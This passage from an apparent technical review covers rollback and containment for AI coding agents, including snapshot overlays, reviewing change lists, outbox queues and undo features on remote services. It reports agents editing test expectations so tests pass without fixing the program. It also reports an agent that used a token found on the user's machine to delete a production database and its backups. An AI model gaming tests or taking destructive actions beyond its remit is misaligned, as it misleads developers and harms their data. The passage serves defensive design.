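This works well for an installation that fails halfway, but it doesn't protect against a harmful command that succeeds. If a test run deleted customers.csv and passed, it would end without an error, so the prototype would keep the deletion and discard its copy of the file.

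The prototype also uses a command's text to decide whether to make a copy, so it has the same weaknesses as command lists. If a command is wrongly listed as safe, it runs with no copy to restore. YoloFS avoids this by staging every write.

Yan reports that the copying adds 14.5% to the running time, but the paper's measurements don't support that figure. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype and 4.69 without it, an increase of about 39%. Most of the extra time was spent copying a 250-megabyte project, and an overlay would avoid most of that copying.

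### Long lists and ordinary-looking edits

A complete list of changes can be too long to read. One of Zhong and colleagues' performance tests repeatedly built the Linux kernel, and the final commit contained more than 100,000 files. Users who regularly see such lists will probably start approving them by reflex, as many do with permission prompts.

Merging only the files the task needs is safer than shortening the list by hiding build output folders, which would also hide any harmful changes there. For the failing test, the developer could accept orders.py and discard everything else, since the build tools can regenerate their output. Software can also check the list for unusual totals. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, cancels a job if it would delete more files than a set limit.

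A short list can be misleading too. Some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected describe agents that changed what a test expected instead of fixing the program. In the failing-test job, this might appear as a one-line edit to a test file, and the developer would have to know the right answer to see that the edit was wrong. Malicious code can look just as ordinary, and it runs with full rights once the developer merges it and starts the program outside the sandbox.

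### Effects outside the copy

Restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse anything that happened on other machines. Let $L$ be the state of the agent's own machine and $X$ the state of everything outside it. If the agent makes a payment and the harness then rolls back, the result is

$$(L_0, X_0) \;\xrightarrow{\text{run}}\; (L_1, X_1) \;\xrightarrow{\text{roll back}}\; (L_0, X_1)$$

Restoring an agent to an earlier snapshot doesn't reverse a payment it has since made, but it does remove the agent's record of that payment. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. Agents that the harness restored after a payment made the payment again in all 10 trials, while agents that it didn't restore never paid twice, so rollback can add to the harm. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties such outside effects to an agent's checkpoints. A harness can at least keep a log of payments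 and messages outside the snapshot, and check it before letting a restored agent repeat one.

Cordon tries to prevent the problem by holding outgoing actions in a queue, or "outbox", until it has checked the whole job. It can then detect, for example, that a message summarises a file with a password in it. When Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 risky jobs, Cordon stopped all of them before any lasting harm, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. However, they designed the jobs around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss more in real use.

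An outbox works for an email that can wait, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue. For example, a test that adds a customer to a remote database and then looks the customer up will fail if the first request is still in the outbox. Sun and colleagues proposed placing a substitute in front of each service to hold back writes and answer later reads as if the writes had happened. A substitute for a database would have to imitate much of what the database does, so a disposable test copy is usually simpler.

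### What remote services would have to offer

The service that stores live data has to provide a way to undo changes to it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how an agent misinterpreted a routine task at a rental-software company and caused a 30-hour outage. A snapshot of the developer's laptop would not have helped, because the database was stored elsewhere.

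In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the hosting company Railway's account of what appears to be the same incident. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a deletion request. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but its programming interface, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway later recovered the data, and now also applies the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to backups.

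Delayed deletion only helps if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. A developer who starts a job at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday morning is away for 63 hours, so a shorter delay could end before they return. The agent's token also shouldn't grant permission to shorten the delay.

A delay on deletions doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. To recover overwritten data, the service has to keep earlier versions, preferably of individual records. If an agent corrupts three customers' addresses on Monday and the developer restores the whole database on Tuesday from a copy made before the corruption, the database loses every order placed since that copy was made.

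A service could also offer a dry run, which reports what a request would change without making the change. The data may change between the dry run and the real request, so the service should refuse the request if the result would no longer match the report. Railway's website has a similar feature for changes to a project's setup. It collects the changes in a list, and the user reviews them before they take effect.

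Some actions can only be offset by a second action. In Yan's example, an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check, so the harness has to tell the cloud company to shut the server down. Similarly, a shop can refund a payment. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, notes that outside commitments often can't literally be undone. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient has already read it. The survey found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.
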